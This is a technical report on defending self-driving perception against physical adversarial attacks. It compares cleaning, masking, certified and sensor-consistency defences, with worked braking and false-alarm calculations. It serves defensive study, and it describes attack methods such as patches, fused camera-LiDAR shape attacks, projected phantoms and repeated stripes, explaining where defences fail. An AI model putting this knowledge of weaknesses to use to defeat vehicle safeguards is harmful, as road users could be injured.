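Input cleaning relies on the perturbation being more fragile than the scene around it. Median blurring, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If noise raises one pixel in a block of nine from 100 to 255 while the others stay near 100, the median stays near 100 and the noise disappears. Inside a large printed patch, however, the attacker controls all nine pixels and therefore the median.

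Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, which removes small changes but not the strong colours of a patch. Randomisation resizes the image, pads its edges or adds noise at random, so the attacker cannot predict the exact values the model will receive. An attacker can respond by using Expectation Over Transformation, the method by Athalye and colleagues, to optimise the pattern over a range of conditions that includes these random changes.

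A diffusion model, trained to produce realistic images, can rebuild the whole camera image. Chen and colleagues used one called DiffPIR, which alternates between removing noise and pulling the result back towards the original image. The perturbation survives if the pull is too strong, and the model may add false details if it is too weak.

Median blurring raised the share of stop signs found under random noise from 63.1% to 89.9%. Against RP2, the only attack in this part of the study designed for physical signs, blurring made almost no difference (83.8% before, 83.6% after), while diffusion raised the share to 90.0%.

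The table below shows the distance model's average errors in metres under Auto-PGD. A plus sign means the model overestimated the distance to the car ahead.

| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.45 | +8.43 | +8.11 | +8.49 |
| Median blurring | +25.57 | +6.65 | +1.37 | +2.20 |
| Bit-depth reduction | +28.87 | +7.89 | +0.75 | +0.94 |
| Randomisation | +5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
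| Diffusion (DiffPIR) | +4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |
| Adversarial training (mixed) | +5.84 | +2.91 | +3.42 | +1.47 |

Randomisation seems to work well at close range, but most of the remaining error probably comes from the defence itself. Random noise alone shifted the average prediction by at most 0.30 metres. With randomisation added, the errors were +4.51 metres at close range and −24.18 metres at long range, almost the same as under attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that resizing and padding destroy what little detail a distant car has. The predictions may then drift towards a typical distance, which would make near cars seem too far away and distant cars too near.

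### What these errors would do to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a stationary vehicle. At the comfortable deceleration of 3.4 m/s² from the stop-sign study, it needs 26.4 metres to stop. Suppose also that the planner starts braking when the predicted distance falls to 26.4 metres, and that the error in each case always equals the average in the table.

Without a defence, the car never brakes. When it is between 40 and 20 metres from the other vehicle, the predicted distance is at least 28.4 metres, and within 20 metres it is at least 34.45 metres. With median blurring, the predicted distance is 26.4 metres when the real gap is 0.8 metres. Blurring reduces the close-range error by almost nine metres, but the car still crashes at nearly full speed.

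With randomisation, the car starts braking on time. Once the gap is under 20 metres, the model overestimates it by about 5 metres, so the planner eases off the brakes and aims to stop about 5 metres too far ahead. This causes a collision unless the planner normally stops with a gap of more than 5 metres.

An error of −21 metres has the opposite effect, making the car brake harder than necessary. Suppose the car is doing 45 mph and the stationary vehicle is 70 metres away. Braking at 2.9 m/s² would be enough, but the model predicts a distance of 49 metres, so the planner brakes at 4.2 m/s². In moving traffic, the car may brake behind a vehicle that is a safe distance ahead, and the driver behind may not expect it. This is less dangerous than failing to brake, but it happens even without an effective attack.

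The study's test was open-loop, so none of this braking took place. The gap in each recording was the one the original driver had kept, whatever the model predicted. In a closed loop, a car that brakes too late would move into the range where the attack is strongest. Needless braking would partly correct itself, because the predicted distance grows as the gap widens. Even so, a car set to follow at 49 metres might settle at about 70 metres.

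### Finding the patch and masking it

A masking defence looks for the patch, covers it with black or smoothed pixels, and passes the result to the detector. It assumes that the patch looks different from the rest of the scene and that enough of the object remains visible around it.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine defences that find or remove patches and two certified defences. They used 13 attacks to optimise 94 patches on 11 detectors, and measured how well each detector still found people. The table gives results for five of the defences.

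| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| SAC | A segmentation network marks patch pixels | 60.9% | 20.6% | 44 ms |
| LGS | It looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | 832 ms |
| NAPGuard | A second detector looks for patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 459 ms |
| PAD | A large segmentation model looks for regions that don't fit the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32,100 ms |
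| NutNet | A generative model identifies regions unlike normal images | 76.5% | 55.8% | 71 ms |

NutNet, published in 2024, was the strongest defence overall and one of the fastest. It was only average at locating patches, whereas NAPGuard located them most accurately but let more attacks succeed. Mask accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the detector finds the person.

Patches that resemble natural pictures are harder for defences to detect. Against one such attack, GNAP, SAC left the detectors' average precision unchanged at 73.5%. But GNAP is also a weaker attack. Without a defence, more conspicuous patches reduced average precision to between 34% and 44%. Defences need varied training data. After retraining on the new patches, SAC's score against an attack absent from the training data rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3% to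 22.4% in the same test.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone from up to 9 metres away, varying the light and angle. Most defences that did well on digital images did well here too. PAD was the exception, because it tended to mistake people for patches and mask them. A car with this defence might fail to detect a pedestrian even when there is no attack.

*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to defend against patches that hide objects and patches that create false ones. It reports better results than earlier defences on two benchmarks and in real scenes. Like all the methods in the table, it comes without a proof. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who know the defence can defeat many of these methods, and that SAC is especially easy to defeat.

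### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A certified defence offers such a proof. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one for image classifiers, which give each image a single label. The defence tries masks across the whole image, large enough and close enough together that at least one must cover the patch completely, so it doesn't need to find the patch.

In a simple example, a strip of six pixels shows part of a stop sign, and an attacker places a patch on pixels 3 and 4 to make the classifier output "speed limit". The patch can be at most two pixels wide, so five two-pixel masks cover every position it could take. In the first round, PatchCleanser applies one mask at a time and records the classifier's label. The table shows what might happen with a strong patch, which still works when half covered, and a weak one, which does not.

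| Masked pixels | Label with a strong patch | Label with a weak patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| 2–3 | Speed limit | Stop |
| 3–4 | Stop | Stop |
| 4–5 | Speed limit | Stop |
| 5–6 | Speed limit | Speed limit |

If all five labels agreed, PatchCleanser would return that label. Since they don't, it starts a second round. For each mask that produced a minority label, it keeps that mask in place and adds each of the five masks in turn.

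With the strong patch, only the mask on pixels 3 and 4 gives the minority label, "stop". That mask already removes the patch, so adding any second mask still gives "stop". All five second-round labels agree, so PatchCleanser returns "stop", even though four of the five first-round masks gave "speed limit".

With the weak patch, "speed limit" is the minority label. PatchCleanser keeps the mask on pixels 1 and 2 and adds each of the other masks in turn. When the second mask covers pixels 3 and 4, it hides the patch and the label changes to "stop". The labels now disagree, so PatchCleanser rejects this "speed limit" label. It rejects the "speed limit" label from the mask on pixels 5 and 6 for the same reason and returns the majority label, "stop".

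The proof requires one condition: the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Given this condition, PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label in any of the three possible cases:

1. All labels agree in the first round. At least one mask removed the patch and gave the correct label, so the shared label is correct.
2. All labels agree in the second round. At least one of the second masks removed the patch, so again the shared label is correct.
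3. PatchCleanser returns the majority label because no minority label survived. If the majority label were wrong, the mask that removes the patch would have given the correct label and been in the minority. All its second-round labels would have agreed, and PatchCleanser would already have returned it.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that the label is correct, because a classifier could give the same wrong label under every mask. Testing the certification condition requires a clean image and its correct label, which a car on the road doesn't have. Xiang and colleagues therefore measure certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that meet the condition. They say they do not guarantee the label of any individual image after deployment. *MRCert* (2026) tries to fill this gap by certifying images that already contain a patch.

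The proof also depends on a limit on patch size. If the patch in the example covered pixels 3 to 5, no two-pixel mask could remove it. The classifier might then output "speed limit" under all five masks, and PatchCleanser would return it in the first round. In general, masks of width $m$ at intervals of $s$ pixels cover every patch up to

$$p = m - s + 1$$

pixels wide. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, PatchCleanser's standard setting uses 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels at intervals of 33. A patch that is 32 pixels wide when the car is 20 metres away is about 64 pixels wide at 10 metres, so a guarantee designed for the first distance no longer applies at the second.

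A designer can assume a larger patch from the start, but the larger masks this requires hide more of the scene. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, certified accuracy fell from 62.1% for the 2% patch to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112. Accuracy on clean images dropped much less, from 84.8% for the undefended classifier to 83.9% for PatchCleanser with the 2% setting. On an easier benchmark with ten classes, certified accuracy against the 2% patch was 96.4%.

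Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the computation in *CertMask* by using a single round of masking, in which exactly $k$ masks cover each possible patch position. When the labels disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority label if no label does. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's. An attacker who knows this rule could try to make a wrong label appear exactly $k$ times, so anyone using CertMask should check how its proof excludes this.

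Other certified methods guarantee only an alarm, not the correct label. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this certified detection, as opposed to certified recovery, and notes that it often needs a fallback. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to images that the model mislabels even without an attack. An alarm is easier to guarantee than a label, but an attacker may be able to trigger it continuously and leave a driverless car without a usable answer.

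### From one label to objects in a moving scene

A street image contains many objects, and the car needs their positions as well as their labels. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question, but it doesn't locate the objects. PatchCleanser suits a distance model even less, because the model's output is a number that can change slightly with every mask, so exact agreement between the outputs isn't a useful test.

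*DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first defence with a provable guarantee against patches that hide objects from a detector. The guarantee covered only about 30% of the objects in one standard dataset and 10% in another, even when the patch filled only 1% of the image and was far from the object. A patch on the object itself is harder to defend against because it can cover the parts most important for detection.

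*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) raised the share of certified objects by a factor of two to six, while clean performance fell by about 1%. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it masks one side of the image and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. If a line separates the patch from enough of the object, one of the masked images shows that part of the object without the patch. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from all the images and removes duplicates.

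ObjectSeeker's guarantee is weaker than PatchCleanser's. For a certified object, ObjectSeeker always outputs a box with the correct label that covers at least a set share of the object, but the box may be too small or too large. A planner that estimates distance from a sign's apparent size could still get the distance wrong. The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects. Because ObjectSeeker keeps boxes that appear in only some of the masked images, a patch that creates a false stop sign in one of them might cause a needless stop.

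A certified defence can do worse against known patches than one without a proof. In a test by Zheng and colleagues with one patch per image, the detector YOLOv3 reached an average precision of 69.2% with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet, which has no proof. However, ObjectSeeker's guarantee for certified objects also holds against patches that nobody has designed yet, while NutNet's score applies only to the attack tested.

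### Speed and the tracker

The methods differ greatly in speed. The times below come from several research benchmarks run on different computers, so only large differences are meaningful. A designer would have to time the methods again on the car's own hardware. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 30 mph.

| Method | Time per image | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No added time | 0 m |
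| Blurring, bit-depth reduction or randomisation | About 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| SAC | 44 ms | 0.6 m |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 1.0 m |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 79 ms | 1.1 m |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 672 ms | 9 m |
| DiffPIR | 1–2 s | 13–27 m |
| PAD | 32 s | 430 m |

Only the first two rows would meet the 20-millisecond limit in the example specification. PatchCleanser's fastest setting uses fewer, larger masks, which reduces certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62% to 44%. ObjectSeeker needs even more computation. It runs the detector 121 times per image with 30 lines in each direction, the setting Zheng and colleagues used. At 10 milliseconds per run, this takes 1.2 seconds unless several processors share the work.

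Xiang and colleagues suggest running PatchCleanser on only some of the frames in a video. The same approach might work for ObjectSeeker with the tracker in the stop-sign study. At 20 frames per second, ObjectSeeker could process about one frame in 24. The tracker deletes a sign only after 40 consecutive misses, so one successful detection every 24 frames would keep the sign.

Finding a new sign is much harder. The tracker needs four detections to create a track, which would take almost five seconds if the attack hid the sign in all the other frames. At 30 mph, the car would travel about 65 metres in that time and then need another 26 metres to stop, so ObjectSeeker would have to start detecting the sign from about 90 metres away. In Wang and colleagues' outdoor measurements, one detector could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 metres.

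## Checks against other sensors, earlier frames and physical law

Stickers that make a detector miss a stop sign leave most other evidence of the sign intact. The metal plate still reflects laser pulses, earlier frames may show the sign clearly, and a map may list a junction there. A consistency check compares a sensor's reading with another sensor's, with earlier frames or with physical law, and raises an alarm when they disagree. It can run outside the perception model, so a designer can add it without retraining the model.

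Every check needs a signal to compare and a rule for when a difference is too large. If two sensors measure the same distance as $a$ and $b$, a simple rule raises an alarm when

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\sigma} > \tau$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in normal driving and $\tau$ is the threshold. Suppose a car compares the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead with a radar reading. If $\sigma$ is 2 metres and $\tau$ is 3, the alarm limit is 6 metres. The Auto-PGD attack on the undefended Supercombo model, which added 34 metres at close range, would trigger the alarm, but the 5-metre error that remained after cleaning with a diffusion model would not.

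A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of ordinary readings exceed three standard deviations. A check that runs 20 times a second makes 72,000 comparisons an hour and would raise about 190 false alarms in that time. If the car reacts only after three alarms within 40 frames, the number falls to about one an hour. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, but low sun or a wet road can disturb many frames in a row. Waiting for the third alarm also delays the car's reaction by at least 100 milliseconds.

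### Agreement between sensors

Cameras, radar and LiDAR can give conflicting readings of whether an object exists, where it is or what shape it has. *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors*, from MIT Technology Review, describes a case with no attacker, in which image-recognition software mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. A LiDAR would measure a flat surface there, so a check could raise an alarm when all the LiDAR points inside a "cyclist" box lie on one plane.

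*Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to stop signs. In the CARLA simulator, an off-the-shelf object detector found a stop sign using only the depth channel, an image whose pixels hold distances instead of colours. A printed pattern doesn't alter this image, so an attacker would also have to change the sign's shape. The paper presents this as a possible defence for objects with a distinctive shape and illustrates it with a single example.

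A real LiDAR measures far fewer points than a simulated depth image contains. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a sign 75 centimetres wide at 30 metres receives about seven points across and three or four down. That is probably enough to show that a flat object is there, but hardly enough to distinguish an octagon from a square.

### Two sensors that each miss 5% of objects

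The usual argument for more sensors is that they rarely fail together. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 5% of objects and their errors are independent, both miss

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25%. However, the car benefits from this only if it trusts a report from either sensor, and then it also inherits the false reports of both. The table assumes that each sensor also reports an object in 1% of empty places, again independently.

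| Rule for accepting an object | Real objects missed | False objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors reports it | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both sensors report it | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 0.73% | 0.03% |

An attacker who can mislead only one sensor will choose an attack that suits the car's rule for combining camera and LiDAR reports. If the car stops when either sensor reports an object, false LiDAR points can stop it. If it stops only when both do, the attacker can keep it moving by hiding an object from the camera. Checking whether the sensors disagree would catch either attack when the other sensor works correctly, but it would not show which sensor is wrong. It would also raise an alarm for 9.5% of ordinary objects, because one sensor often misses what the other finds. A third sensor allows a majority vote but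 costs more.

Errors are also rarely independent. Fog weakens both cameras and LiDAR, and a small or distant object is hard for both to detect. If $p$ is the miss rate of each sensor and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

A correlation of 0.2 raises the 0.25% to 1.2%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%, about half the miss rate of a single sensor.

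### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

Both calculations average over ordinary objects, but an attacker chooses the object. In 2021, Cao and colleagues presented an attack that used the shape of one object to mislead camera and LiDAR together. The traffic cone in the survey by Shen and colleagues comes from this attack. An object's shape determines where laser pulses hit it and affects its outline and shading in a camera image, so an attacker can search for one shape that lowers the confidence of both detectors. If both miss the object, their outputs match and a disagreement check raises no alarm.

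One possible defence is to rely less on recognition. The cone still reflects laser pulses even if the LiDAR's detector fails to classify it as an obstacle. A simple geometric rule could treat any dense cluster of points above the road surface as something to avoid, whatever its class. The vehicle would brake needlessly more often, since spray, steam and plastic bags can also reflect laser pulses.

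Other attacks exploit measurements that the sensors cannot check against each other. According to Duke University's *WARNING* (2022), researchers there misled a combined camera and LiDAR system about the distance of objects without being detected. A single camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so if an attacker shifts the LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight, the direction still matches and the two sensors appear to agree. The researchers suggested that cars might need optical 3D sensing, or data from nearby cars, to be fully protected.

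A new type of sensor also has its own weaknesses. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat sources* (2026) describes three vulnerabilities in thermal cameras. An attacker with no access to the camera can use nearby heat sources to make a vehicle miss real obstacles or detect ones that don't exist. The researchers developed filters that remove misleading heat signals in real time. Without such filters, a thermal camera added to help a car find pedestrians at night could also let an attacker stop the car.

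### Stereo depth

A stereo camera is one way to add optical 3D sensing. It takes two images from slightly different positions. For each point in the left image, the software searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. The horizontal shift between the two points is called the disparity $d$, and it gives the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$, the baseline, is the distance between the cameras. The ground vehicle in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) had a baseline of 0.3 metres, which the paper describes as common in driving systems. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels at that baseline.

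This geometry is a useful check on models that estimate depth from one image. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduced a test set of 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces. These patterns easily mislead single-image models, but stereo disparities can reveal that the surface is flat.

Whether stereo can show which explanation of an image is correct depends on the baseline and the distance. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) reports that 404 stereo photographs misled twelve depth models in 33.4% of cases. The stereo check, with a baseline of 63 millimetres, could distinguish between the competing explanations for only a minority of the images and abstained on the rest.

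An error of $\Delta d$ in the disparity shifts the distance by roughly

$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\Delta d$$

At 10 metres, a quarter-pixel error in disparity produces a depth error of 8 centimetres with the vehicle's baseline and 40 centimetres with the 63-millimetre one, assuming the same focal length. At 40 metres, the depth error is 1.3 metres even with the longer baseline, so a stereo check could hardly distinguish a real cyclist from a picture on a van.

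The two images from a stereo camera are also not independent measurements. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that used a scratch in front of one camera of a commercial stereo pair. The attack worked even though the other camera had a clear view, because every disparity depends on both images. The paper suggests that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path instead of the depth output.

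### Stripes that match in several places

Stereo matching has a further weakness with repeated patterns. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes it with a matching cost $C(x,d)$, which is low when a point $x$ in the left image resembles the point shifted by $d$ in the right one. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for every whole number $n$, as long as the shifted point still lies on the pattern. Suppose stripes on the back of a van 10 metres away repeat every 10 pixels. The correct disparity is 30 pixels, but 20 and 40 pixels give almost equally good matches. These correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres, so a small disturbance could make the van seem much farther away or much closer.

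*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) reports that researchers led by Sara Rampazzi tested several sensors, classical algorithms and AI models for this weakness and found it in all of them. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

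For classical algorithms, the team developed a software change that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the algorithm from choosing a wrong depth. For AI-based systems, they modified the models to respond differently to these patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled facility. The announcement includes no detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays. The researchers are due to present the study at the ACM CCS security conference in November.

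Classical stereo software commonly uses a uniqueness test, which can detect an ambiguous match. The test compares the lowest matching cost with the next-lowest one elsewhere in the row. If the costs are 100 and 300, for example, it accepts the best match. If they are 100 and 102, it rejects both and leaves the distance blank. The test adds little computation because the algorithm has already calculated the costs. But it may leave a hole in the depth map where the van is, so the planner must not treat a blank as free space.

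Testers also need suitable patterns. In *DepthVanish*, plain repetition inside a small patch had almost no effect, and the model predicted 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away. A stereo model might therefore resist a small striped patch without any defence, so more structured patterns are a better test. The Florida researchers did find, however, that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. Stereo vision can also be attacked without stripes. *DoubleStar* (2021) targeted obstacle avoidance that relies on depth estimation, and *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025) presented a physical attack on stereo depth for driving.

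### Does the object move like its class?

Checks against earlier frames need no extra sensor. A tracker already stores each object's position, size and speed, and these should fit the object's label. If a detector labels something a pedestrian while the tracker measures its speed at 13 metres per second, either the label or the speed is wrong. A designer can use ordinary recordings to learn how each class normally moves, then have the system raise an alarm when a track is very unlikely for its label.

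This check might have helped against the patterned shirts in the previous tests of Simlingo, where two walking pedestrians made the car stop for a sign that didn't exist. A fixed stop sign should stay in one place on the map, but a flower on a shirt moves at walking speed, about 1.4 metres per second. If the car can locate the supposed sign to within 30 centimetres, setting the alarm to go off after 1 metre of movement leaves some margin for error. The pedestrian takes 0.7 seconds to walk that far, during which a car at 30 mph travels almost 10 metres. A faster alarm would require a lower limit or more accurate positions. The check could also raise false alarms about real stop signs that move, such as the ones school crossing guards carry.

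Earlier frames can also help when an object vanishes. If the detector has found a sign in 30 frames and then loses it at 20 metres with nothing in the way, the loss is reason to raise an alarm. The tracker in the stop-sign study gave some such protection by accident. Neither method helps if the attack hides the object from the start, because then there is no track to check.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) cites *That Person Moves Like a Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) as a defence that uses consistency over space and time. It notes that such defences often rely on bounding boxes or classification scores, which end-to-end driving models do not provide.

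### AD² and attacks on whole driving models

To avoid this dependence, Sahu and colleagues built their detector, also called AD², to work directly on camera images. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views, facing left, centre and right. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block, a network component that relates its inputs to each other, compares the three camera views, and another compares the two frames. A final layer labels the current frame as benign or as one of three attacks.

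The attacks are Poltergeist, which uses sound to blur the image; ESIA, which adds coloured strips through electromagnetic interference; and SNAL, which digitally adds patterns that a detector wrongly identifies as objects. Sahu and colleagues simulated all three by editing the camera images. SNAL requires access to the image data, so it isn't a physical perturbation as this report uses the term.

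They first ran the attacks in closed loop in CARLA, without the detector, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. The table shows the driving scores under Poltergeist for two driving programs.

| Program | No attack | Every 11th frame | Every 4th frame | Every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 100 | 36 | 18 | 0.13 |
| Interfuser | 74.2 | 70 | 26.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser's score of 36 corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles, each of which multiplies the score by 0.6. Blurring about two frames a second was enough to cause them. Interfuser's score fell less at that rate, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller. The controller's caution also made Interfuser stop needlessly, and without an attack it ran out of time before finishing the route.

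Both programs combine camera images with LiDAR data, yet the attacks succeeded without altering the LiDAR data, because a network trained to combine two sensors may still depend heavily on one. For a second sensor to provide protection, the software has to either compare the two readings explicitly or be trained to drive with one of them missing.

The results for the other attacks are erratic. Under medium ESIA, Transfuser scored 100 when the interference affected every fourth frame but 21.6 when it affected every eleventh. Interfuser scored higher under continuous medium ESIA than with no attack at all. Most scores are exact products of the penalty factors, which suggests that each setting had only one run. Differences between neighbouring settings could easily be chance, but the collapse under continuous blur is much too large to plausibly be chance.

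Sahu and colleagues then tested the detector separately, on 4,450 pairs of recorded frames. They trained it on one CARLA route and tested it on another. Every method in their table identified all the Poltergeist frames.

| Method | Benign frames labelled as attacks | SNAL frames identified | ESIA frames identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA (CoP), which looks for unusual images | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
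| LAP4, which measures sharpness | 10.2% | 0% | 12% |
| CyberDet, a larger neural network | 2.5% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD² | 0% | 100% | 100% |

AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet, and had about one twentieth as many parameters as CyberDet. Even if a car's computer were 50 times slower, AD² would take 8 milliseconds and meet the 20-millisecond limit in the example specification. CyberDet's false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every two seconds at 20 frames per second.

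The perfect score does not show that AD² meets the example specification. The test contained 1,780 benign pairs, and zero errors in that many independent trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17% (at 95% confidence), which could mean 120 false alarms an hour. The specification allows one needless stop per 1,000 km, or about 1.5 million frames at 30 mph, so the test would have to be far longer. Dirt, glare and raindrops would also affect real cameras.

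The test included only the three attacks that AD² had learned. The network may have learned to recognise blur and coloured strips instead of inconsistencies between cameras or frames, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. It also included no printed patches. A patch on a wall is a real object that appears in the right place in overlapping cameras and moves naturally from frame to frame, so a consistency check is unlikely to reject it. Sahu and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they leave for future work how the car should respond to an alarm.

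The closed-loop results still matter for the alarm rule. If the car reacts only to alarms in three consecutive frames, an attack on every eleventh frame will never trigger a response, even with a perfect detector. A rule that requires three alarms within 40 frames would work, but the third alarm would come 1.1 seconds after the first, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 15 metres.

### Shadows, reflected light and context

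Physical law offers a check on false objects, because a solid object blocks the light behind it. Suppose a LiDAR sits at height $H$ and reports an obstacle of height $h$, lower than the sensor, at distance $D$. On flat ground, a real obstacle leaves a region without laser returns behind it, of length

$$s = \frac{Dh}{H-h}$$

For a sensor at 1.8 metres and an obstacle 0.9 metres high at 10 metres, this shadow is 10 metres long. An attacker who injects false points with a laser can fake the obstacle, but many of the sensor's own pulses may still reach the ground behind it. If 200 pulses normally hit that part of the road and the attacker replaces 60 of them, 140 ground points remain in the supposed shadow. A check could raise an alarm when the shadow contains more than, say, 20 ground points.

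This takes one full sweep of the LiDAR, or 100 milliseconds for a sensor that rotates ten times a second. Bushes and wire fences can cause false alarms because they let some pulses through. The check cannot detect the shaped cone of Cao and colleagues, which is a solid object with a normal shadow. A designer could reverse the rule and look for shadows with no reported object in front of them.

Projected images call for a different comparison. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* describes an attack, demonstrated at a 2021 security conference, that briefly projects ordinary pictures onto the road or nearby objects. In a variation, a picture appears for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The attacker needs to know only how long the picture must remain visible, not how the perception model works. Driving systems ignore very brief detections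 so that dirt or debris doesn't trigger them. A longer minimum would stop more phantoms but delay the response to real objects, and a vehicle at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in half a second.

One defence against such phantoms uses three neural networks. The first checks the surface, because a stop sign projected onto a brick wall shows the bricks. The second checks whether the brightness is consistent with reflected ambient light. The third checks the context, such as whether a stop sign belongs on a motorway bridge. Together they caught 97.6% of phantoms and wrongly classified 2% of real objects as phantoms.

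At a 2% error rate, a car would wrongly flag one in 50 real signs on average, and the defence could cause a violation if the car then ignored that sign. An attacker can also project a stop sign where one is plausible, such as beside a junction, and a real temporary sign at roadworks may look out of place.

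## What the machine does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes the machine's behaviour. If a detector recognises an attack but the planner keeps using a false distance measurement, the car crashes just as it would have without the detector. Designers have six main responses and often combine them.

| Response | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Another sensor for the same quantity, and a way to tell which one is wrong | The machine has less information |
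| Substitute an estimate | A model of how the machine moves | The error grows with time |
| Slow down | No extra equipment | Journeys take longer |
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | An attacker can provoke stops |
| Hand over to a person | Someone attentive, and time to react | The machine travels on in the meantime |
| Switch to a simpler, trusted controller | A controller that can take over safely from the current state | It still depends on some measurements |

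The best response to an alarm depends on the machine. A robot arm above a table can usually hold still. A drone has to land first, and Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) warn in *SpecGuard* that an emergency landing may put it in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands.

An estimate can replace a sensor only briefly. Suppose a drone stops trusting its GPS and calculates its position from the last trusted reading and its accelerometer. A constant acceleration error $b$ shifts this estimate by $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ after $t$ seconds. If $b$ is 0.05 m/s², the estimate is off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20.

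Handing control to the driver also takes time. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, a car at 30 mph travels 34 metres before the driver brakes, so the car must be able to drive safely or slow down by itself until then.

### How many alarms to wait for

At 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 frames gives about 7 false alarms an hour. The example specification for stop signs allows one needless stop per 1,000 km, a distance that takes about 21 hours at 30 mph. A car that stopped at every alarm would make about 150 needless stops over that distance.

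The designer can make the car wait for $k$ alarms in a row. If $p$ is the false-alarm rate per frame and false alarms are independent, the car reacts needlessly about $72{,}000\,p^k$ times an hour. For two alarms in a row, that is once in 1,400 hours. But real false alarms tend to come in clusters. If $q$ is the chance that another false alarm follows the first in the next frame, the rate is

$$72{,}000\; p\,(1-q)\,q^{k-1}$$

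The table uses $q = 0.5$. The last two columns show how far a car at 30 mph travels between the first attacked frame and its reaction.

| Alarms in a row | Needless reactions per hour, independent | Needless reactions per hour, clustered | Distance, perfect detector | Distance, detector that misses 10% of attacked frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0 m | 0.1 m |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 1.8 | 0.7 m | 0.9 m |
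| 3 | Almost none | 0.9 | 1.3 m | 1.8 m |
| 5 | Almost none | 0.2 | 2.7 m | 4.0 m |
| 8 | Almost none | 0.03 | 4.7 m | 8.2 m |

When alarms are clustered, the car has to wait for eight consecutive alarms to meet the specification. If the detector misses one attacked frame in ten, the count often restarts, which nearly doubles the distance.

A graded response partly avoids this problem. The car could slow down at the first alarm and stop only after the eighth. Slowing from 30 to 25 mph shortens the comfortable braking distance from 26 to 18 metres, and a false alarm then delays the car by only a few seconds.

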